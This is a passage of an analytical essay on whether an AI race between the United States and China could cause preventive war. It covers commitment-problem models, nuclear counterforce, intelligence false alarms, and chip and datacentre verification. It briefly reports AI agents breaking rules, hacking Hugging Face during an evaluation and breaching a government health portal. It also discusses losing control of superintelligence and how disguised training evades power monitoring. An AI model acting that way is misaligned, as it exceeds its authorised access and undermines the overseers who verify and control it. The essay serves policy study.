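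He expects the same pressure to affect armed forces. A state that lets AI systems respond faster than its officers can think gains an advantage, so its rivals have to do the same. Two such systems could then start a "flash war", a military version of the stock market's sudden crash in 2010, before anyone understood what was happening. This could happen even if neither government wanted a preventive or preemptive war.

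Rendall and colleagues describe another danger, which remains even if no war breaks out. A race leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The winner might then build a superintelligence it could not control. They cite recent cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. That incident is evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of present systems, but not that a superintelligence would escape them permanently.

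People who believe advanced AI would give a decisive advantage will find it harder to dismiss the danger of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.

A racing state could reduce the risk by sharing what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think AI safety research could spread in the same way, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing would not require a treaty or a pause, but it would make the race safer only if competitors took the time to use the research.

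### Deterrence that nobody manages

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and the other between superpowers, in which the only constraints are financial and physical. His account leaves out nuclear deterrence, which gives each superpower a strong reason not to bomb the other's data centres. Both superpowers also have hackers who could interfere with a rival's project, whether or not their governments have ever discussed doing so.

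Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. Even if the United States and China agreed to race freely, they would still have to worry about a Russian attack.

The ability to sabotage an AI project deters its developer only if the developer expects an attack and changes its plans. Mazarr found little sign that either the United States or China thinks this way. Deterrence in an open race in 2026 is therefore incomplete and unmanaged. Nuclear weapons discourage the most violent attacks, but fear of sabotage does not appear to restrain the race itself. Neither government has told the other which AI project, if any, it would use force to stop.

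In an open race, if one country seemed close to superintelligence, the other might have to improvise a threat to attack in the middle of a crisis, perhaps after bypassing normal procedures, as some participants in the exercise by Predd and colleagues wanted to do. The developer might then get no clear warning until the other government had begun preparing to attack. A fragile balance with agreed red lines could be safer, even if both sides remained ready to strike. But if superintelligence never offers a decisive advantage, neither side may ever have enough reason to threaten an attack, and red lines would add a danger that an open race would have avoided.

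## Would falling behind be fatal?

As Levy observed, the motive for preventive attack grows with the size and speed of the expected shift in power. One reason is that a state about to be overtaken cannot rely on its rival's promise to treat it well. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

### A promise nobody could enforce

War is destructive, so two governments that understand their situation should usually both do better by settling. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes a hypothetical state, Strongland, with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. If they divide what they are quarrelling over roughly 80 to 20, they both avoid the destruction of a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could stop rational states from finding such a bargain. One obstacle is that states know their own strength and resolve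 better than others do, and gain by bluffing about them. Another is that they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain.

Fearon traces preventive war to this second obstacle rather than to the growth of a rival's power in itself. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would accept, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. An American president could sincerely promise never to use a superintelligence against China, but the president in office when the system was finished could break that promise, and no court could enforce it.

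Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows why the size and speed of a shift in power matter. A state that is strong for now can fight and lock in some share of what is in dispute. To prevent this, the other side must promise concessions worth at least as much over the coming years, but it would make most of them after the balance has shifted in its favor. If the shift is large and fast enough, the other side will certainly want to break its promise. The strong state foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. Powell finds the same basic mechanism in preemptive attacks, the subject of the earlier game of reciprocal fear.

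### How far a state must fall

In a small model of this problem, two states share a stake worth 1 a year, which could be territory, trade or influence. They value next year's gains at d times this year's, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole stake for good, which is worth 1/(1 − d), and fighting reduces each side's payoff by c. The declining state would win with probability p₁ now and p₂ next year.

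Fighting now is worth p₁/(1 − d) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the best it can hope for this year is the whole stake, worth 1. Next year the rising state need offer only enough to match what fighting would then bring, which is p₂/(1 − d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d[p₂/(1 − d) − c]. The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than that, which after multiplying through by 1 − d becomes:

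p₁ − d·p₂ > (1 − d) + c(1 − d)²

The left side grows with the expected fall in power. The right side contains two reasons to wait: what the rising state can hand over this year, and the benefit of putting off the cost of war. The results below use d = 0.9 and an even chance of winning today (p₁ = 0.5).

| War cost (c) | Chance of winning next year (p₂) | Left side | Right side | Does the state attack? |
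|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.095 | 0.11 | No |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | No |

When p₂ is 0.40, fighting now is worth 4 and fighting next year is worth 3, or 2.7 in today's terms. The rising state would have to hand over 1.3 this year to make up the difference, but only 1 is available. When p₂ is 0.45, it needs to hand over only 0.85, so a bargain is possible.

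The speed of a decline matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.50 to 0.40 over two years instead of one, passing through 0.45, the rising state could keep the peace by conceding 0.85 in the first year and 0.80 in the second. A state's chance of winning could even fall from 0.50 to below 0.20 over four years without the state ever preferring war, if its rival conceded nearly everything in the meantime. So a slow decline may ruin a state without giving it a good moment to attack.

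That assumes a generous rival. The 0.85 is more than twice the 0.40 that the declining state would receive if power were not shifting. A government would have to make its largest concessions just before becoming dominant, and it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing doing that. If the rival would concede no more than half the stake, war would follow whenever p₂ was below about 0.49.

A war cost of 50, which represents nuclear retaliation, is five times the value of owning the whole stake forever. At that cost, no fall in power leads to war. The formula understates this restraint because it assumes the state will fight next year even when it would do better to give in and get nothing. If the state can give in, any war cost above 4 keeps it from attacking.

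A government might still attack for either of two reasons. First, it might expect its attack to stay below the nuclear threshold. If a limited strike costs 1 but might escalate into a war costing 50, the expected cost stays under 4 as long as the chance of escalation is below about 6 per cent. Second, it might expect to lose its power to retaliate if it falls behind, which would make defeat much worse than losing the stake. Much therefore depends on whether AI could take away a nuclear deterrent.

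### Fearon on the nuclear deterrent

Fearon, whose work did much to explain preventive war, doubts that AI will give nuclear powers good reason for one. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If AGI made the United States much richer, that would only widen an advantage that already isn't enough to let it overthrow the North Korean government.

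Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government fighting for survival cares a great deal.

To escape this, a country would need either a strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers and any hidden weapons. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He cites Edward Geist, a researcher who thinks combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, and decoys can make the task as hard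 as the defender likes.

The other side can also get around missile defences by using missiles that change course unpredictably, or by delivering bombs without missiles. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

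He concedes that his argument assumes AGI does not bring something like reliable mind control. He also concedes that a modest improvement in first-strike capability could set off a dangerous arms race and make both sides more afraid in a crisis. AGI could also help whoever had it first take territory that a nuclear opponent did not consider vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. These would be serious losses, but the United States and China would both survive them.

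### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

The newsletter writer pimpale takes the opposite view in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A counterforce strike targets an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and does not require superintelligence. In it, AI does most programming and office work, and speeds up engineering enough to make practical weapons that are now too expensive or too slow to build.

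The attack would come without warning in peacetime, when bombers and mobile launchers sit at known bases and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. New sensors would find the victim's submarines, and interceptors would stop any missiles that its surviving forces launched. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success by Pimpale's figures. In the scenario, the attacker adds thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this once it had a large enough lead in AI.

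Present interceptors fall far short of a reliable defence. If the United States fired two at each of 22 incoming missiles, and the chances were independent, four or five missiles would get through on average. Even a defence that stopped each warhead 99 per cent of the time would have only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of 100. Pimpale accepts that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than building a defence, but argues that an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise the next. That may be true of clever countermeasures, but the attacker's speed matters less against simple ones, such as keeping more submarines at sea.

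Fearon has the stronger case where nuclear forces are well prepared. Pimpale's scenario is a useful warning to states that keep most of their forces in port or garrison, but such states can disperse them without winning an AI race. The estimate of two to five years also weakens the argument for bombing data centres early. If a state needed years after an AI breakthrough to build the satellites and interceptors that would threaten anyone's deterrent, its rivals would have other chances to respond. An attacker could disguise some of this work, as pimpale suggests, though disguising 100,000 interceptors would be hard.

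### When preventive attack is most likely

Even if AI cannot defeat a nuclear deterrent, leaders might fear what it would do to their economy or conventional forces. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) offer a framework for judging how strong that fear would have to be to prompt an attack. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a later version in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, with four variables: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive strategy would work, its costs, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

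The first three correspond roughly to the probabilities and the war cost in the model above. The fourth is about what peace would be like. Burdette and Demelash count both war and excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger. A declining state that expects its rival to leave it alone has much less to fear, which is why most countries do not consider attacking a friendly neighbour that is growing faster.

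They find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. In those circumstances, leaders might gamble on an attack if they thought they could avoid a general war. Slow adoption lowers the risk, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

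Overall, however, they consider war unlikely in absolute terms, and they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

In the model, a state that is ahead can have more reason to attack than an evenly matched one, which may explain the second finding. An evenly matched state that expects to lose everything attacks only if the war cost is below 4. Suppose AGI has given a state a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the state expects this to fall to 50 per cent when its rival catches up. It then attacks at any cost below 8, because fighting now is worth so much more to it. AGI might also make its attack more effective and less costly. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns a country that is behind and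 wants to sabotage the leader, but the leader may be more tempted to attack. Nuclear retaliation would still put the cost far above 8.

History also gives some reason to expect restraint. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare. Industrial growth usually takes decades to change who would win a war. Those who expect an intelligence recursion think AI will be an exception, so the argument depends on how quickly AI will increase a state's power.

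### Why AI power might arrive gradually

If AI power arrives as gradually and unevenly as Mazarr expects, there will be no single moment when one state can impose its will on the rest. He thinks areas such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and unpredictable for a huge gain in intelligence to produce an equally large gain in results.

Even when AI makes discoveries quickly, people have to test them and manufacturers have to make the products. Mazarr thinks many advantages will take years to become tangible. He also expects developers to need new kinds of models and more varied computing systems to reach superintelligence, so the leader would have no single decisive method to monopolise. Fearon adds that governments face an internal obstacle, because a brilliant design for a drone swarm becomes a military capability only after people in factories and the armed forces,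 who often want different things, have made thousands of decisions.

In the model, this is the case of slow decline, in which a state never has a good moment to attack. Mazarr's argument about speed is stronger than his argument about unevenness, because a country does not need to lead in every field to frighten a nuclear rival. If AI advanced first in finding submarines or breaking into military networks, slow progress in biology would do little to reassure that rival. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change how governments think, but he expects leaders to see that progress is gradual and to be calmed by it.

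### The evidence in 2026

Automated AI research is the most plausible cause of sudden progress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that their companies were close to fully automating it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judged in an August report that this claim had empirical support but remained uncertain. It also noted that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028. In a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

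The evidence is best for programming. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people. IFP says the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. That is close to the average since 2019, but METR (January 2026) found in *Time Horizon 1.1* that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered some recent models' scores by up to 20 per cent.

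Research also takes judgement about which experiments to run, and the evidence on this is thinner. IFP reports an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days each, the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent. The result is impressive, but it covers only one problem and two people, and it comes from the company that made the models.

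Whether any of this has sped up AI progress is disputed. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models have set a steeper trend, but Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, had found no recent speed-up as of August. Automation could be doing a growing share of the work without yet changing the overall pace, perhaps because the experiments and the remaining human work take as long as before.

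Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go, and pimpale applies this to AI research too. If AI did 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster and the other 10 per cent took as long as before, the whole would go about nine times faster. If the slow part were half the work, the whole would go less than twice as fast. IFP likewise says that full automation might only keep the present trend going.

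Pimpale puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at about seven months and says it could easily reverse, since China's greater industrial capacity would help it in a longer race. Seven months is much less than the two to five years Pimpale allows for building the weapons for a disarming strike. If the gap stayed that small, the second country would have similar AI well before the first had finished its weapons.

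However, if progress sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a country that reached that speed seven months before its rival would gain almost six years of progress at the old pace. The rival might narrow the gap by stealing the model, and weapons would still take time to build. Even so, the small lead today doesn't rule out a large one later, though the automation of programming doesn't show that anyone will gain one soon.

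IFP wants the United States to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, because a longer lead would give it more time to manage the risks of automated research. The same policy could make China expect to lose more power. IFP also recommends using the official US-China dialogue to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities, which might ease some of China's fear.

### A false belief is enough

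Leaders decide whether to attack based on their beliefs, as Mueller stressed, and those beliefs may be badly wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a disarming strike is unrealistic, but the editors warn that fear of one could still cause a preventive attack. Mazarr also accepts that leaders who expect a sudden, decisive advantage might attack even if none was coming.

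A state could choose war even if its leaders thought the danger was probably imaginary. Suppose the evenly matched state with a war cost of 1 thinks its rival's AI will either leave it with nothing or change nothing. If b is the chance of the first outcome, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4(1 − b), or 4.6 − 3.6b, while fighting now is worth 4. The state therefore attacks if b is above one in six.

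A government would need much stronger fears to start a nuclear war. With a war cost of 50, fighting now is worth −45. A government that thought domination would be as bad as nuclear war, at −50, would still wait even if it was certain of being dominated, because the losses from war would come sooner. If it put domination at −100, and expected to lose nothing more if it avoided domination, it would attack only if it put the chance of domination above about 51 per cent. A leader would have to believe that life under the rival would be terrible and be quite confident that domination was coming, whereas a leader who expected the attack to stay limited would need neither belief.

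Clark thinks people who advise governments face an awkward choice. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, but withholding that information would be hard to defend. AI companies are already explaining it publicly, and what they tell investors and American officials also reaches Beijing. A Chinese leader who reads that OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate their research by 2028 may reasonably suspect exaggeration. But if the expected losses from an attack seemed small enough, the leader might order one even with only a one in five chance that the companies were right and that the result would be decisive.

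## Can rivals tell when the danger point is near?

A leader who would attack at a one in five chance of disaster must estimate that chance. Under MAIM, the estimate would come mostly from intelligence reports about a rival's laboratories, so the balance depends on how accurate those reports are.

### What shows from outside

Jason Ross Arnold based his criticism of MAIM on this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Governments can watch data centres being built, estimate their power use and keep a rough count of the chips inside. Arnold thinks these signs reveal too little, because AI also advances through new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior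 officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

The purpose of a project is just as hard to see. A data centre where thousands of copies of a model answer customers' questions looks much the same from above as one where the copies do AI research. An intelligence recursion could begin with a company's existing model, running internally on chips the company already owned, so there might be no new building for a satellite to photograph.

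Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. In the first, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence and sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In the second, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. A government that thinks the second mistake would be fatal will tend to risk the first.

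Speed makes both mistakes more likely, since a laboratory might make a breakthrough before spies can report it and officials can agree on what it means. The work is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models, by Arnold's count, and several have more than one site. A state that fears sabotage could spread false information to make itself look further behind, and a rival that found out would have little reason to believe later reassurances.

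Arnold thinks China can track American progress more easily than the United States can track China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and leading Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. The United States can at least examine the models that Chinese companies publish. If he is right, the United States is more likely to misread its rival. American laboratories could reduce this imbalance by improving their security, but only by making their progress harder for China to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a sabotage regime needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to see the project and disrupt it. A company would have trouble achieving that level of security even if it wanted to.

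Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come from the race itself. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push rational states towards early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair account of where the fear comes from, but under MAIM governments must also prepare sabotage and show they are willing to use it. A false alarm is more dangerous when a government has a plan ready, so MAIM helps overall only if its transparency measures arrive early enough to offset that added danger.

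### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good intelligence service would raise mostly false alarms if its rival were rarely close to a breakthrough. For example, a service might review 1,000 suspicious events, such as a laboratory that stops publishing or a sudden jump in its electricity use. If the rival is close to a breakthrough in 2 per cent of them, there are 20 real cases. Analysts who raise the alarm in 80 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the others would raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about 25 per cent of their alarms would be correct.

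| Case (per 1,000 alarming moments) | True alarms | False alarms | Breakthroughs missed | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| Detection improves to 95% | 19 | 49 | 1 | 28% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 16 | 10 | 4 | 62% |
| 10% of alarming moments are real | 80 | 45 | 20 | 64% |

Better detection helps a government miss fewer breakthroughs but barely makes its alarms more believable. Alarms become much more believable when the false-alarm rate falls, though this doesn't help analysts catch the breakthroughs they miss. A frightened government will probably spend its money on detection and may also tell its analysts to report weaker evidence, which adds false alarms.

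The last row shows why forecasts matter. Two governments could have the same satellite photographs and equally good analysts, but the one that expected superintelligence soon would have more reason to believe an alarm.

In the earlier model of preventive war, an evenly matched state that expected a limited conflict attacked once it saw more than a one in six chance of being left with nothing. If alarms were right a quarter of the time, and a true alarm meant that outcome, this state would attack on the first alarm, with a 75 per cent chance of doing so by mistake. A state that expected a nuclear war, and feared domination even more, attacked only when it saw a chance of about 51 per cent. It would ignore the same alarm but act on one that was right 62 per cent of the time. Better intelligence would therefore give this second state better grounds for attacking, but would also make it willing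 to attack.

### Where to draw the line

With a red line, analysts know what to look for and developers know what to avoid. AGI would be a poor red line, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that a threat tied to it would be vacuous and do little to shape what a rival expects. AI abilities grow unevenly, and no single test can determine whether a system matches people at most cognitive tasks, so one government could announce that its rival had crossed the line while the rival sincerely believed AGI was decades away.

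An intelligence recursion is a more promising choice because it is an activity. Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were engineering the next generation on their own. Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years, and that if that were still too little time, the same inspections could support an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

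A government that needed two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it and one to sabotage it would have plenty of time if the process took a year, but too little if it took three months. The projections may be right, but nobody has seen a recursion, and the signs would be faintest at the start, when sabotage would be most useful. An earlier red line is therefore safer, if states can agree on one.

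Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" also work without a precise line. Neither comparison fits very well. A government that shuts down a power grid knows what it is doing, whereas a laboratory could drift into a recursion as its staff checked a little less of the work each month. A court can rule on what was reasonable, but Washington and Beijing would each decide for themselves whether the line had been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuing talks would narrow the disagreement. Until they did, a vague line would make more innocent activity look alarming, so any one alarm would be less likely to be right.

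Disclosures by AI companies in 2026 suggest that the recursion line is already blurred. Anthropic's models had beaten two human researchers on one safety problem, but the July letter from AI company employees described full automation of AI research as close, not complete. Since only fully autonomous research counts as a recursion, a laboratory where AI systems did 99 per cent of the work and an employee approved each experiment with little scrutiny would still be permitted, though it might be almost as dangerous as one with no employee involved. A rival might therefore attack before the last 1 per cent was automated.

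Governments could replace the word "autonomous" with a number, such as a cap on the computing power a laboratory may give to AI-run research. The line would be clearer, but somebody would have to measure what the laboratory's chips were doing.

### Finding the chips

Data centres are easy to find only if they are large. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, puts the boundary at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. In one test the paper cites, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

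Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is probably far smaller because the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

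Satellites mostly give earlier warning. They can show that someone is building a large data centre, but not what it is for. The world already has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that estimate is probably too low. With more satellites, a government would spot hidden projects sooner but would also have more innocent buildings to worry about.

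Chip tracking does more to prevent false alarms. Almost all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. After that, a chip's response time could help confirm its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could cheat by having another device answer in its place. Even so, an accurate register might have ended Arnold's imaginary scare by showing that the stockpiled chips were going to ordinary cloud data centres across China.

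### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still tell permitted work from forbidden work. Electricity meters help somewhat, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of finding training hidden in a data centre whose owner claims only to be running finished models. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, calculating and then exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. A detector that looked for this pattern caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more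 computing to train an equally good model. The statistical test also suits long-term monitoring, because inspectors can check it every day without the chance of a false alarm accumulating.

This would help significantly against secret training, but it would catch recursive self-improvement late. AI systems designing their successor have already been trained, so their activity would look like serving customers until they began training the new model.

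Other methods look inside the data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing:

- security features built into the chips, which could log what they run;
- taps on the network cables between chips;
- sensors that record power use and similar signals;
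- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- each state's own spying.

States could start on the last three fairly soon, but how well they worked would depend on how loyal the staff were and how well they lied. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. One example is the network tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic, and the tap would not cover undeclared chips.

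Simpler forms of inspection could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that states could have joint monitoring of data centre gates in under two years, largely with the kind of fences and cameras that companies already use. This would show whether anyone was moving chips in or out, but not what the chips were computing. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors could not be sure they were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then check that the chips stayed off.

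### What to do with a doubtful finding

A false alarm does less harm if a government can investigate it before attacking. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful steps for an inspecting state that finds something ambiguous. It could ask for an explanation, then concentrate its inspections on the suspicious site, then ask to see more than the rules normally allow, perhaps including the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. It could also impose a partial penalty, so that nobody could cheat through many small, doubtful violations.

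In the base-rate example, the service raised 65 alarms, of which 49 were false. If a closer inspection confirmed 90 per cent of the true alarms and wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of the false ones, about 14 true alarms and 5 false ones would remain, so about 75 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be true. The inspection would prevent attacks based on the other 44 false alarms, but it would also cause the service to miss one or two more breakthroughs.

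The temporary shutdown may be the most valuable step, because waiting for better evidence is much safer while the rival's chips are off. But it would cover only the chips that inspectors knew about, and a groundless suspicion would cost the accused state a lot of money. Unless the states had already agreed to such shutdowns, a demand for one would sound like an ultimatum.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

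The United States and China have none of these inspections, only a dialogue and a plan for a channel to communicate about incidents. The two sides held a first discussion of AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recounts that American officials announced plans for the channel before the presidents met in Washington later that month. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, only the plans for the channel and for more talks in November.

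The US-China channel could help most when an AI system does something that looks like an attack. One of OpenAI's agents has already breached an Australian government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. A prompt call, followed by technical records the other side could check, might convince them.

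Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about what should prompt a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computer systems without permission. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn a rival about an incident it does not know about.

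In November Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A faster warning could make matters worse if it lacked enough detail to show that the incident was an accident.

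The hotline would help much less with a suspected breakthrough. If American analysts thought a Chinese laboratory had begun a recursion, Beijing would deny it whether or not it was true, so they would learn little from the denial. An offer to let inspectors in would be better evidence, because a laboratory that had begun one would be less willing to make it. The hotline could carry such an offer, but only if the governments had agreed beforehand on what inspectors could see.

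Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

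If both sides kept to it, the understanding would reduce the danger of a false alarm, because a person can doubt a warning, as Petrov did in 1983, but it would not make the warning more accurate. It also might not cover the sabotage that MAIM relies on, since a government could decide that quietly corrupting a training run is not a major military operation.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries. According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, these companies had been training their models in South-East Asian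 data centres. The new limits may slow the companies, but may also push some of that training into China, where American analysts would find it harder to monitor.

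## Does protecting AI facilities steady the balance or upset it?

Hiding a training run from a rival also makes it harder to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race between hidden, heavily fortified projects would cause panic, so they want states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities so that nobody could hope to gain by attacking them. Both arguments borrow from Cold War nuclear strategy, in which the superpowers protected their weapons and left their cities exposed.

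### Safe weapons and exposed cities

In the 1950s many Western writers assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Albert Wohlstetter replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that the bombers would have to survive the attack before they could retaliate. Even if the Americans kept them at ten separate bases in extremely strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

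He thought a retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles, and surviving an attack was only one of them. The country also had to be able to afford the force and run it safely in peacetime, and its leaders had to be able to order an attack. The weapons then had to reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defences, and destroy their targets despite any shelters. To reduce the risk of an accidental war, American bombers that took off on a doubtful warning would turn back unless they received a further order.

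The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept missile defences weak enough to penetrate. It banned nationwide missile defence (State Department, 1972). Each superpower could defend one area around its capital and one around a group of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. Both countries had well over a thousand long-range missiles, so 200 interceptors could not have saved their cities from retaliation.

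Wohlstetter wanted some defences for cities because he thought they might raise the number of survivors from 50 million to 120 million in a war that began by accident. But he later added, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, that being able to blunt a badly planned attack might look like preparation for a first strike unless the country could also retaliate after a well-planned one.

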